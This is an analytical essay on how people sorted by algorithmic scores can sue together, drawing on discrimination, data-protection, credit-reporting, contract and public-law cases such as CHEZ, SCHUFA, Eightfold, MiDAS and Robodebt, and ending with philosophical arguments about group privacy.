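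The lawsuit alleged that SafeRent relied on credit history, which tends to be worse for Black, Hispanic and low-income applicants, and gave no weight to housing vouchers, which guaranteed landlords a regular payment. SafeRent replied that landlords made the decisions. In 2023 a federal judge allowed the discrimination claims against it to proceed. SafeRent settled in 2024 for $2.28 million without admitting fault and agreed to change how it scored voucher holders.

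The case shows that a group can obtain money by challenging a score, but its plaintiffs had two advantages that the deposit claimants lack. Massachusetts forbids landlords to discriminate against tenants because they receive housing assistance, so voucher holders were themselves a protected group under state law. Applicants also know without being told whether they have a voucher. The case settled, so no court decided whether SafeRent could justify the score.

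### The federal withdrawal from disparate impact

Louis and her fellow claimants relied partly on disparate-impact liability, which the federal government has since set out to abandon. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to end such liability "to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in the law firm Crowell & Moring's client note *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026).

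On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department announced an opinion by its Office of Legal Counsel that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers towards decisions based on race. Under the opinion, an employer only has to show that a practice is reasonable, is useful or serves a valid business purpose. The claimant has to prove that the practice directly caused the disparity and offer an equally effective alternative. Almost any model that predicts better than guessing would meet the employer's part of that test. In the deposit example, the 12 missed defaulters might be enough to show that the alternative is not equally effective.

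The Transportation Department followed the next day by rescinding part of its civil rights regulations, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reported that in July the Education Department decided to treat school policies as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, also gave up disparate impact cases that summer, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

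The EEOC has gone furthest in withdrawing its own guidance. It announced that it had voted to rescind its guidance on employers' use of arrest and conviction records. In October it submitted a proposal for White House review that would withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

The EEOC is also moving to stop collecting evidence on the make-up of employers' workforces. Law360's *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports* describes a July vote to propose ending the reports that provide it. Kim and Eisler had proposed extending those reports to the outcomes of algorithmic decisions.

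### What private plaintiffs and states can still do

None of this repeals a statute. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), another law firm's note, stresses that the Justice Department's opinion does not bind federal courts and that private plaintiffs can still sue under Title VII. It also summarises a rebuttal by former EEOC leaders, who object that the department's opinion relies on a single justice's separate opinion in Ricci v. DeStefano (2009) and would let employers use AI screening tools without checking that they measure what a job requires. One of those leaders, former EEOC chair Charlotte Burrows, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that civil rights law is one of the few existing ways to hold employers accountable for automated decisions.

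How much private plaintiffs have lost depends on the field. The Transportation and Education rules applied to bodies that receive federal money, and only the government has been able to enforce rules of that kind since the Supreme Court's 2001 ruling in Alexander v. Sandoval. In housing, disparate-impact claims rest on a 2015 Supreme Court decision, Inclusive Communities, which an agency cannot undo. Credit claims are more vulnerable because the Supreme Court has never decided whether the federal lending statute allows disparate-impact claims. The deposit claimants' case would probably fall under that statute, since American law generally treats electricity billed after use as a form of credit.

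The larger danger is that the courts will adopt the government's reasoning. Crowell & Moring expect defendants to use it in future cases, and the Supreme Court has recently narrowed other laws that cover effects as well as intent. Kim and Eisler think algorithms could help disparate impact survive, because a measured disparity with no other explanation can expose hidden discrimination, and even sceptical judges tend to accept that purpose. That argument may save cases with a large disparity that nothing else explains. It would help less with the electricity supplier's ratio of 1.4, which unpaid bills could readily explain.

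States can act on their own. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general said in guidance that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable in housing, lending, employment and other areas, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2026), which campaigns against housing discrimination.

State laws differ widely, according to a survey of workplace rules by the law firm Epstein Becker Green (2026). Illinois now expressly applies its human rights law to employers' use of AI. Connecticut will bar employers from defending a discrimination claim on the ground that an automated system made the decision. Texas requires proof of intent, and Colorado replaced its duty to guard against algorithmic discrimination with narrower notice and disclosure rules, which take effect in January 2027. These laws mostly concern jobs, so an electricity customer would have to rely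 on a state's general civil rights or consumer law. Claimants are also still testing proxy theories under the older federal statutes. In June 2026 the court in Mobley v. Workday let one plaintiff argue that screening tools use gaps in employment as a proxy for disability.

### Deliveroo's ranking of riders in Bologna

The doctrine is under less political pressure in Europe, where an Italian labour court issued one of the earliest rulings against an algorithm. The case concerned the food-delivery company Deliveroo, which scored its riders separately on reliability and on working during busy periods. Riders with better scores could book shifts earlier in the week, which gave them first choice of hours. A rider who missed a booked shift or cancelled it less than 24 hours ahead lost reliability points.

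Three trade unions challenged Deliveroo's system for ranking riders, and the Tribunal of Bologna ruled for them on 31 December 2020. It held that the ranking treated riders who stayed away because of a strike the same as riders who simply did not turn up. Italian law protects workers' beliefs, and the court took these to include trade-union commitment, so it found indirect discrimination. Deliveroo made exceptions for accidents at work and technical faults, so the court concluded that the company could have considered other reasons for absence and had chosen not to.

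The court ordered Deliveroo to pay the unions €50,000 and to publicise the decision. The company had already stopped using the system. No rider received compensation, because the unions had sued in their own right and had not named individual victims.

The unions knew the rule that lowered a rider's score, and its effect on strikers followed from the rule itself, so they did not need figures like those in the deposit example. The court also counted it against Deliveroo that the company had not explained in detail how the ranking worked. The electricity claimants would benefit if a court treated their supplier the same way for refusing to explain its score. They would still have to establish some link with a protected trait, which is harder to see in a score built from car type and dozens of other features than in a penalty for missed shifts.

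### CHEZ and the meters on the pylons

In the example, a discrimination claim limited to the protected group covers 3,120 people and leaves out the other 8,880, although they paid the same deposit because of the same formula. The Court of Justice's 2015 judgment in CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria (case C-83/14) may allow them to claim too.

CHEZ put its customers' electricity meters about 1.7 metres high in most places, but in a district of the town of Dupnitsa where most residents were Roma, it fixed them to pylons at six or seven metres. It said this was to prevent tampering and illegal connections. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a grocer's shop in the district and was not Roma, complained that she could not read her meter.

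The court held that she could rely on the EU directive against race discrimination because the principle of equal treatment also protects people outside the ethnic group concerned who suffer the disadvantage alongside it. The court expressly extended this protection to both less favourable treatment and the "particular disadvantage" that defines indirect discrimination.

The judgment left the facts to the court in Sofia but gave it strong directions. If CHEZ had introduced the practice because most residents were Roma, that was direct discrimination, and the judgment mentioned the company's statements that Roma were mainly responsible for the illegal connections as possible evidence. If ethnicity had not been the reason, the practice could still be indirect discrimination. Preventing fraud was a legitimate aim, but the company applied the measure to everyone in the district, whether or not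 they had tampered with a meter, kept it in place for a very long time, and made residents feel under suspicion. The Sofia court had to consider whether a less restrictive method would have worked.

### Could the other 8,880 join?

The wording of CHEZ favours the flagged applicants outside the ethnic group. The supplier applied one formula to everyone, the formula puts the ethnic group at a particular disadvantage, and the other flagged applicants suffer the same disadvantage. A similar principle took effect in Britain in 2024. Section 19A of the Equality Act 2010 lets someone outside the protected group claim indirect discrimination if a practice puts them at "substantively the same disadvantage" as the group.

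The facts here are less favourable than in CHEZ, where Nikolova got an unreadable meter because her shop stood in a Roma district. About three quarters of the electricity cluster do not belong to the protected group, and the formula may have flagged many of them for reasons unrelated to that group. Someone whose car type pushed her over the cut-off can hardly say that she suffered because of a bias in how the model treats addresses. The Court of Justice has also been cautious since CHEZ. In Jyske Finans (2017), a Danish lender asked customers born outside the EU and the wider European free-trade area for extra proof of identity, and the court held that a person's country of birth does not by itself establish ethnic origin.

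An expert could narrow the dispute by rerunning the model on the applications with every applicant's address set to the same average value and the same cut-off. Flagged people who then fall below the cut-off had to pay a deposit because of their address. Whatever their own ethnicity, they are the closest equivalents of Nikolova. Those who stay above it would have had to pay anyway. If other features, such as car type, also act as proxies, the expert would have to repeat the test for those.

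In *Tuning EU equality law to algorithmic discrimination*, Xenidis (2021) argues for a broader reading of the law, in which courts treat protected grounds as ways of capturing how society produces disadvantage rather than as fixed traits. On that view, living in a district that companies treat as suspect because of its residents could be enough, which fits Nikolova's position. This reading would help people a model flagged because of such an address, but not those in a cluster with no link to any disadvantaged group.

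Protection also depends on the field. The race directive covers goods and services, including electricity, and a separate directive does the same for sex. The directive on age, disability, religion and sexual orientation applies only to work, so if a model set larger deposits for older customers, they would have a claim only under national law.

Even a generous court would have to decide what the flagged people outside the protected group are owed. In the example, the less discriminatory model flags 9,360 of them, compared with 8,880 under the original, because 12,000 people are still asked for a deposit and fewer of them come from the protected group. The supplier would say that most of the 8,880 would have paid under a lawful model too, and that compensating them would go beyond undoing the discrimination. The claimants' best reply is that the deposit itself was unlawful, because instalments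 or a prepayment meter would have spared everyone from paying it.

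## Legal wrongs that do not depend on a protected category

The shopkeeper's claim in CHEZ still depended on an ethnic group. If the supplier's formula has no link with any such group, the 12,000 flagged applicants can sue together only over an unlawful act that the supplier committed against each of them, whatever their cars or incomes.

Courts are used to groups like this. In 2022 a three-week coding error led Equifax, an American credit agency, to send lenders inaccurate credit scores. The consumers who sued needed nothing in common beyond the error, and Equifax agreed to pay $100 million, according to Law360's *Equifax Agrees To $100M Deal To End Credit Score Error Suit*. The deposit claimants have a harder task because the supplier's model worked as the supplier intended, so they have to find a rule that the supplier broke in building or using it.

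### Processing without a legal basis

Under Article 6 of the GDPR, a company may process personal data only on one of six legal bases, such as consent, a contract, or a legitimate interest that the person's own interests do not outweigh. Article 5 also requires the company to process data fairly and openly, use no more than it needs, keep the data accurate, and delete them when it no longer needs them. The company must be able to show that it complied, so claimants do not have to prove that it didn't. They must prove that the company processed their data and, if they want compensation, that the breach caused them damage.

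The supplier would rely on its legitimate interest in avoiding unpaid bills. It would then have to show that it could not protect that interest just as well with less data. The expert's model without addresses missed only 12 of the 600 future defaulters, which suggests that the supplier hardly needed the addresses. This argument does not depend on anyone's ethnicity, so everyone in the cluster can make it.

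The claim is open to too many people. The supplier ran all 400,000 addresses through its model, so it wronged the 388,000 unflagged applicants in the same way as the flagged ones, though few of them could show any damage. Within the cluster, someone whose car alone put her over the cut-off would have paid the deposit even without the breach. Members' claims could also differ if the supplier obtained consent from only some of them.

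A limit on how long data may be stored can define a group more clearly. The German credit agency SCHUFA used to keep records of personal insolvency discharges for three years, although the public register deleted them after six months. In December 2023 the Court of Justice held, in joined cases C-26/22 and C-64/22, that a credit agency may not keep such data longer than the public register does. Anyone whose record was more than six months old had the same complaint. SCHUFA had shortened the period earlier that year, which it said affected about 250,000 people.

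The accuracy principle is of limited use here. If the supplier records that an applicant belongs to a group in which 5% default, the record is still true even if she pays every bill. It would be inaccurate if it listed the wrong car or described her as a defaulter.

### When a cluster label is personal data

These rules apply only to *personal data*, which the GDPR defines as information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A finding that drivers of a certain car default more often is not personal data, because it concerns nobody in particular. It becomes personal data when the supplier applies it to a named applicant and writes "flagged" in her file. In Nowak (2017), a case about a candidate's marked exam script, the Court of Justice held that information relates to a person if it is linked to them by its content, purpose or effect. It counted the examiner's comments as the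 candidate's data, even though they were someone else's opinion of him. A score is a similar opinion produced by a machine, and the label "flagged" affects the applicant by making her pay €1,000.

Cases are harder when the labels are not attached to names. Suppose the supplier replaces each name with a code and sends the files to an outside firm, which returns a list of codes and cluster numbers. In EDPS v SRB (2025), the Court of Justice held that coded data are not necessarily personal for every recipient; it depends on whether the recipient has means it is reasonably likely to use to identify the people. The supplier is still handling personal data because it holds the key to the codes, but the outside firm may not be.

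The Digital Omnibus, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to amend EU digital law, would add a similar test to the GDPR's definition of personal data. Information would not be personal for a company that cannot identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use, even if another company can. The Commission could also specify when coded data stop being personal for certain companies. The EU's data-protection authorities opposed the new definition in a joint opinion in February 2026, arguing that it went well beyond the court's case law. The proposal is separate from the AI Act amendments that the EU adopted in July 2026.

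The change would matter most to people in clusters that companies build from device codes or browsing records, because an advertising firm could say that it knows them only by a number. They could then not require that firm to tell them how it had labelled them, or sue it under the GDPR. The change would make little difference to the deposit claimants' case against the supplier, which has to know its customers' names to bill them. But if the supplier bought its model from a firm that saw only files with codes in place of names, the claimants might lose their claim against that firm.

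### Fully automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In SCHUFA (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, the Court of Justice rejected the argument that companies that sell scores make no decisions.

A bank refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a negative assessment of her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had reached the score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method in general terms, but kept the inputs and weights secret and said that its customers made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise the law would have a gap, because the bank responsible for the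 decision could not explain the score, and SCHUFA, which could explain it, would not be responsible.

The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so a company breaches it even if nobody objects. This helps people in an inferred group, who usually do not know there is anything to object to. Claimants must prove that there was a decision, that it was solely automated and that its effect was significant. A supplier's demand for €1,000 before it connects a home should meet the last condition, since the customer in the Dun & Bradstreet case had lost only a €10-a-month phone contract.

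The supplier's procedure is the same for everyone, but a few members may have had a human review. If staff studied 150 borderline files before demanding the deposit, those applicants would drop out, and the other 11,850 would still share a claim. A token review would not defeat an applicant's claim. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had deactivated some drivers by automated decision, because human involvement was hardly more than symbolic.

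Article 22 has exceptions for explicit consent, decisions authorised by law and decisions necessary for a contract. The supplier would probably rely on the last and claim that automation was necessary. The claimants could reply that staff could have made the decisions. If a clerk needs ten minutes per file, 12,000 files take 2,000 hours, or a little over a year's work for one person. The supplier could afford that to protect itself against €600,000 in unpaid bills. The Digital Omnibus would defeat this argument, because the Commission's text allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract "regardless of whether" a human could have made them. The claimants would then have to argue that the deposit itself was unnecessary, or that the supplier denied them human review and a chance to contest the decision, both of which Article 22 would still require.

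### Undisclosed scores in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, but the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 regulates companies that collect information about people and sell it for decisions on credit, insurance or jobs. The statute calls such a company a *consumer reporting agency* and its product a *consumer report*. Among other duties, the agency must let people see their files and investigate entries they dispute.

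In January 2026 two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI, whose software ranks job applicants for large employers. Eightfold allegedly gave applicants a "likelihood of success" score from 0 to 5 (National Law Review, *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports*, 2026). The plaintiffs say that it compiled files on them from sources such as social media, location data and online activity. It also attached labels such as "team player" and "introvert", according to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). The law firm Jones Walker stresses that the plaintiffs claim only that the ranking was secret, not that it was biased. They therefore do not need to know which kinds of applicant it ranked lowest.

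The plaintiffs need to show that Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency, that its scores are consumer reports, and that it skipped the steps the law requires. Nearly all of this depends on Eightfold's business and is the same for everyone it scored. Class members may differ in what data Eightfold held on them and whether an employer ever looked at their score.

Eightfold denies that it is a consumer reporting agency. In April 2026 it asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it only makes software that employers use to analyse, for their own use, information that applicants provide (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). In its July reply, it added that it neither compiles dossiers from outside sources nor sells reports (MLex, *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case*, 2026). In September, Epstein Becker Green still listed the case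 as an open test of whether the FCRA covers such scores. The main factual dispute is therefore where the data came from.

Two older decisions by federal courts in northern California help Eightfold. In *Sweet et al v. Linkedin Corporation* (2015), the court dismissed an FCRA claim over a tool that helped recruiters find an applicant's former colleagues, partly because users had given LinkedIn their job histories so that it would share them. In Skiles v. Tesla, the plaintiff complained that Experian had given the carmaker his "Mosaic" score, a marketing score based on aggregate data. The *Order Granting Motions to Dismiss* held that he had not adequately pleaded that the score was a consumer report. The more a cluster label describes a type of household instead of one person's record, the easier it is to argue that the FCRA does not cover it.

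Even if the plaintiffs win on these points, the damages depend on whether Eightfold's violations were wilful. National Law Review puts fixed damages at $100 to $1,000 per wilful violation. If a violation was only careless, claimants have to prove an actual loss. In Safeco v. Burr (2007), the Supreme Court held that a company does not act recklessly, and so does not act wilfully, if its mistaken reading of the FCRA was reasonable. Eightfold can point out that no appeal court had decided the question and that, as FindLaw reports, the federal government withdrew its 2024 guidance on such data in May 2025.

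The plaintiffs also rely on a California statute on background checks. In another case, a worker sought $10,000 from Walmart under the same statute, according to Proskauer's *Parsonage v. Wal-Mart Assocs., Inc.* (2026). The statute excludes class actions from this fixed amount, which could otherwise add up to a very large total across a class.

Whether claimants need a concrete injury can depend on the court. Eightfold moved the case from state court to federal court, where they do. In June 2026 a California appeal court held that FCRA claimants in state court do not need one, which deepened a split among the state's appeal courts (Fliegel and Simons, 2026, *California Courts of Appeal Split on State Law Standing Requirement*). The case concerned a trucking company's background checks on job applicants, and the ruling revived a class that the trial judge had broken up for lack of such an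 injury. If the federal court finds that secrecy alone did not injure Eightfold's applicants, it should normally send the case back to state court instead of dismissing it.

### A broken promise in an insurance contract

A company can also bind itself to make decisions in a certain way. UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, which are private versions of public health insurance for older and disabled Americans. In 2023 the families of two members who had died sued it over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. They allege that UnitedHealth used the estimates to stop paying for care that patients' own doctors still thought they needed. The group consists of patients for whom the tool predicted a short stay, and they share no diagnosis or protected trait.

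In February 2025 the judge in Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let those based on the contract go ahead. The plaintiffs rely on plan documents that said clinicians would make the coverage decisions. According to Chipman and Graham's *AI in insurance coverage decisions* (2026), the court allowed discovery into the AI tool because the question was whether UnitedHealth had kept that promise. In March 2026 the court granted all or part of the plaintiffs' discovery requests in six of seven categories, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

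The plaintiffs have to prove the promise, its breach and a loss. The promise is probably the same in every plan, as is any company-wide policy on following the tool, but the breach could vary. According to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth company behind the tool, has said that it is not used to make coverage decisions. If clinicians sometimes overruled it, the court may need to know what happened to each patient. The complaint alleges that more than 90% of appealed denials were overturned, but also that only about 0.2% of members appeal. Those who do presumably have the strongest cases, so the 90% figure does not show how often the tool was wrong about everyone else.

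The loss varies most, because one patient may have gone home early and another may have paid tens of thousands of dollars to stay. In *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the plaintiffs therefore propose to measure it by a "price premium", the amount that members overpaid for a plan that did not deliver what UnitedHealth had promised. This makes the loss much more uniform, but it also adds people who never needed care after leaving hospital, because they overpaid too. The claim then no longer rests on what the tool predicted about anyone. Most Medicare Advantage members also pay no premium beyond the standard one for public Medicare, so UnitedHealth could argue that they overpaid nothing.

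In August 2026 UnitedHealth asked the court for leave to amend its defence. The plaintiffs' response shows that the dispute is about the filed-rate doctrine, under which courts will not award damages that would in effect rewrite a price regulators have approved. The court had not yet decided whether to certify a class. Its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, had moved the deadline for the plaintiffs' expert evidence on certification to September.

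Class members in Lokken should be easier to identify than those in another case against a UnitedHealth company in the same federal court, because the Lokken plaintiffs can ask for the records of a tool that produced a prediction for each patient. According to Bloomberg Law's *UnitedHealth Unit Defeats Class Bid Over HIV Prevention Coverage* (2026), a judge in the other case refused in March 2026 to certify a class of patients who said the company had not fully covered HIV-prevention care, because their expert had to infer from claims data why doctors had ordered certain tests.

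### Michigan's fraud flags

Public bodies owe people duties that private companies do not, including a duty to hear them before taking their property. From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to look for fraud. The software compared claimants' reports with employers' and sometimes spread a worker's quarterly wages evenly over the weeks, which made it look as if people had earned money while on benefits. It then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer checked. If no answer came within ten days, it recorded a finding of fraud. The agency demanded the benefits back with a penalty of four times the amount and 12% interest, and took the money from wages and tax refunds.

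The agency later reviewed 22,427 findings that MiDAS had made without human involvement and found that 93% were wrong. Among 31,206 findings with some human involvement, 44% were wrong. These add up to about 35,000 false accusations, though the most commonly reported total is 40,000.

The only thing the victims in Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency had in common was that the state had accused them and taken their money without a proper hearing. They sued under the due process clause of Michigan's constitution. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court held that their claims arose when the agency took the money, not when it sent the notices, so being flagged was not in itself the injury. In July 2022 the court held that they could claim damages, and that October the state agreed to pay $20 million, having already refunded about $21 million. The refunds varied with the amount taken from each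 person, but none of them had received a proper hearing.

### Robodebt

The Australian government's Robodebt scheme used the same kind of shortcut on a far larger scale. From 2015 to 2019 it took people's yearly income from tax records, divided it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income they had declared while on benefits. Anyone with uneven earnings could appear to have under-reported. For example, a student might earn A$13,000 between July and December, then claim benefits from January to June and correctly declare no income. Averaging would give her an income of A$500 a fortnight for the whole year, and she would face a demand for repayment unless she could disprove that figure with old payslips.

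In a November 2019 test case, the Australian government accepted that average income was not enough to prove a debt. In the class action Prygodicz v Commonwealth, the Federal Court found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million from them. The government cancelled the debts, refunded the money and paid a further A$112 million in a settlement shared by about 400,000 people, or around A$280 each before legal costs. Members whose debts the government could support with other evidence received no money from the settlement, so only people whose debts depended on the unlawful method shared the fund.

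The claimants had found it easy to show that the government had no right to the money, but harder to win compensation for distress by suing for negligence. In 2023 a royal commission published evidence that officials had known of the legal problems. Claimants then sought to reopen the settlement and allege misfeasance in public office, which requires that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or did not care whether they were. This requirement is also the same for every member, because it depends on what the officials knew. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to the court's approval.

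### Curing the fault and keeping the model

Critics can argue that such claims punish a procedural fault and leave the unfair sorting in place. Eightfold could send every applicant a disclosure form, and the electricity supplier could have a clerk look at every flagged file, but the same type of car would still count against next year's applicants.

The same point could also reduce the compensation. In Carey v. Piphus (1978), schools had suspended pupils without a hearing. The Supreme Court held that if a school could show it would have suspended them anyway, the pupils could recover no more than a dollar unless they proved that the lack of a hearing had itself harmed them. The electricity supplier would similarly argue that a clerk with the same file would have demanded the same deposit.

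How far this argument goes depends on what the model was used to find out. MiDAS and Robodebt produced claims about the past, such as whether someone had earned money in a particular week, and a payslip could prove them wrong. A proper hearing would have cleared most of the people whom MiDAS accused without human involvement. No procedure could have fixed Robodebt, because an average can't prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight. The deposit model makes a forecast, and no applicant can disprove a 5% chance of default. She could still bring evidence that the model didn't use, as Mary Louis did with her 16 years of rent payments, and a clerk with the authority to waive the deposit might do so. But a review would probably help only some of the 12,000.

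Some of the GDPR's rules are substantive. When SCHUFA had to delete insolvency records sooner, it lost information that had counted against people. After the ruling on SCHUFA's scores, the German government drafted a bill that would have banned the use of addresses in credit scoring, but it lapsed when that parliament ended. Critics who call these protections merely procedural are right about disclosure claims under the FCRA and largely right about Article 22, but wrong about claims that a company had no right to use certain data or that a public body had no basis for a debt it claimed.

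### The wrongs compared, and the deposit

| Wrong | What claimants must prove | Same for every member | What may differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing without a legal basis (GDPR Articles 5 and 6) | The company processed their data, and this caused damage | The features it used and its reasons | Consent; whether the unlawful data changed the result |
| Solely automated decision (GDPR Article 22) | An automated decision with a significant effect | The procedure and the cut-off | Human review of some files |
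| Undisclosed scoring (FCRA) | The seller is a reporting agency, the score is a report, and it skipped required steps | The seller's business and product | The data held; whether anyone used the score |
| Breach of contract | A promise, its breach and a loss | The wording and company policy | Whether staff overruled the tool; the loss |
| Unlawful public decision | The body had no legal power or gave no fair hearing | The method | Money taken; whether a real debt existed |

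For European applicants in the deposit case, Article 22 offers the best common claim. It covers everyone whose file no human seriously considered, and the supplier's records will show how often staff departed from the score. The claimants should also challenge the use of addresses, because that claim concerns the model itself and would still hold if a person reviewed each file. It would mainly help applicants whose address put them over the cut-off, though.

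American applicants would have fewer legal options. A supplier that scores people with its own model for its own use is not a consumer reporting agency. If the supplier bought the score from such an agency, the applicants could sue the agency for breaching its own duties, but most courts do not let individuals sue a company for failing to tell them that a credit report counted against them.

A contract claim depends on what the supplier promised. If its terms said it would assess each application individually, all the flagged applicants who accepted those terms could rely on that promise. Public-law claims can be brought only against a public supplier, such as a city-owned utility. In Memphis Light v. Craft (1978), the Supreme Court held that a public utility must give customers a chance to dispute a bill before it cuts them off. That decision protected existing customers, and a new applicant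 who has to pay a deposit would struggle to show a right to be connected without one.

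## Group privacy and other arguments for protecting the cluster itself

Suppose the electricity supplier fixes every fault described so far. It drops addresses from the model, tells applicants their scores and has a clerk read each file, and an expert finds no link with any protected group. It still asks 12,000 people for €1,000 each because they resemble people who left without paying. Any grievance they still have must be that the sorting itself wrongs them. Philosophers and lawyers have argued this in several ways. Most of their arguments are for changing the law, though a few European provisions are broad enough for a court to use already.

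### A right that belongs to the group

Privacy law mostly protects people as individuals. In *Group Privacy*, a collection of essays by lawyers, philosophers and social scientists, Taylor, Floridi and van der Sloot (2017) object that data analysis usually targets types of people. For example, a shop that wants to advertise to pregnant women in Oxford does not care who each woman is. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, had already argued in *Open Data, Data Protection, and Group Privacy* that the law weighs the individual against society but overlooks the group.

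Floridi's chapter in the collection argues that a group can hold a right to privacy. He first explains what makes a set of people a group. Any n people can form 2ⁿ groups, counting the empty one, so three people can form eight, and Floridi thinks it is pointless to ask which of them are real. In his view, people design groups by starting with a purpose and deciding which features matter for it, which determines who belongs. One of his examples is an American class action over Electrolux clothes dryers that could catch fire. The purpose of the lawsuit determined that the group consisted of people who had bought certain dryers between 2002 and 2011.

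This helps answer the objection that all classification creates groups, so a law protecting them would have no limits. The supplier's 400,000 applicants could be divided into a vast number of groups, but the supplier picked out one and made its members pay. On this view, only groups that someone has used for a purpose need protection. That still leaves too many, since student discounts and cheap night tariffs also pick people out for a purpose. Floridi answers that a grouping is justified only as far as its purpose is. The supplier's purpose was to prevent unpaid bills, so the claimants would have to explain what is wrong with that.

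Floridi uses a pile of books to explain how a group can have a right that its members lack. The pile can catch fire because each book can, but it may be too heavy to carry even though every book is light. On a moderate view, group privacy is like the fire risk, in that the group has it only because each member does. Floridi's example of this kind of right is a Californian law that lets minors delete their old posts. He argues that some privacy is more like the weight. When relatives and friends hold a private funeral, the right to that privacy belongs to the mourners together, not to any one of them.

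If the deposit cluster held a right of this stronger kind, a representative would sue in the cluster's name. The natural remedy would be to undo the grouping, for instance by deleting the flags and barring the supplier from using them again. Any money would belong to the cluster as a whole, which could hurt its members. The representative might settle for a smaller deposit in future, leaving an applicant who wanted her own €80 in lost interest with no claim.

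The funeral is a poor model for the cluster because mourners know one another and want the same thing. The dryer case fits better, but it supports the moderate view, since each buyer had a claim over his own dryer and the class action only combined those claims. Floridi also holds that privacy protects the information that makes a person or group what it is, so a breach attacks its identity. But the profiling gives the cluster its identity, so if the supplier had respected a group right to privacy, there would be no cluster to hold that right.

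Floridi partly anticipates this. He compares a profiled group to a slice of cake, which exists only because someone cut it, and notes that profiled people often object to the profiling itself. He argues that the profiling, once discovered, gives them what they need to act together. That is a good reason to let the 12,000 sue over what has already happened, but it does not show that the right belongs to the cluster rather than to them.

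### Whether a cluster is the right kind of group

The philosophers Michele Loi and Markus Christen agree with Floridi about funerals but not about clusters. They think the phrase "group privacy" covers two different things. The first is confidentiality, which they name after the saying that what happens in Vegas stays in Vegas. A group has it when all the members know certain facts about one another and outsiders, or at least a particular set of rivals, do not, as when an American football team plans its next play in a huddle. Groups with a shared history or shared plans can have a right to such confidentiality. For example, if a player has a personal problem that keeps him from training, his club has its own interest in hiding this from opponents.

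*Inferential privacy* is the extent to which outsiders cannot draw valid conclusions about someone's sensitive traits from the available data. Profiling threatens it. In the deposit cluster, the usual pattern of confidentiality is reversed, because the supplier knows what the members have in common and the members do not.

Loi and Christen deny that anyone has an absolute right to inferential privacy. Such a right would have let smokers at the time veto the research that linked smoking to cancer, which later generations needed. People also cannot help drawing some conclusions, such as guessing from a few signs that a friend has lost her job. Loi and Christen accept that there may be a more limited right against inferences that others could reasonably avoid, but they argue that it would belong to individuals rather than groups.

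They reach this conclusion under both main theories of what rights are for. If rights protect interests, the 12,000 applicants each have a similar interest in keeping their money, but they share no common good beyond that. If rights give their holder control over other people's duties, nobody can exercise that control for the cluster, because it has no way to make decisions. If the members organise themselves, they become the kind of group that can hold rights.

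But an association of members is not the cluster. If 500 flagged applicants find one another and adopt rules, they have a common will, but the other 11,500 still know nothing, and the association can represent them only if the law allows it. So on Loi and Christen's view, flagged people sue for themselves or somebody sues in their names, and each receives her own remedy.

The hardest cases for this view are those in which nobody has handled any individual's data. Nathaniel Raymond, who ran a project that monitored violence in Sudan by satellite, gives a hypothetical example in the volume edited by Taylor and colleagues. A United Nations agency publishes a map showing which refugee camps have received the most new arrivals. The map leaves out a centre for former child soldiers. Another agency writes in a blog post that it helps such children in the camp with the largest influx, without naming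 the camp. An armed group combines the two and abducts the children. Loi and Christen could rightly say that each child was wronged, but a right held by each child over her own data would not have stopped either publication. The children were also endangered together without needing to be organised as a group.

Brent Mittelstadt, a researcher in data ethics, takes a middle position that fits this case better. He writes about ad hoc groups, which analysts assemble for their own purposes and which may not match any legally protected group. He argues that people in such a group have a collective interest in how others create and use information about it. He would weigh this interest alongside individual privacy and the benefits of the analysis, so it would not give smokers a veto.

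For the deposit applicants, Mittelstadt's idea would matter most where the law already requires balancing interests, as the GDPR does when a company relies on its legitimate interests. An authority that looks at one applicant weighs €80 in lost interest against the supplier's need for security. If it counted the whole cluster, it would weigh nearly €1 million. The authority itself would then act for all 12,000, probably by ordering the supplier to change the practice.

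Other contributors to the 2017 volume also emphasise procedure more than a new right. Ugo Pagallo allows that groups might have a right to sue those who process data. Alessandro Mantelero would rely on data-protection authorities to protect people who do not know they have been grouped. Bart van der Sloot notes that the European Convention on Human Rights originally let groups and organisations complain about breaches of privacy, but that its court later reserved such complaints, in principle, for individuals. A collective claim would therefore partly revive an older idea.

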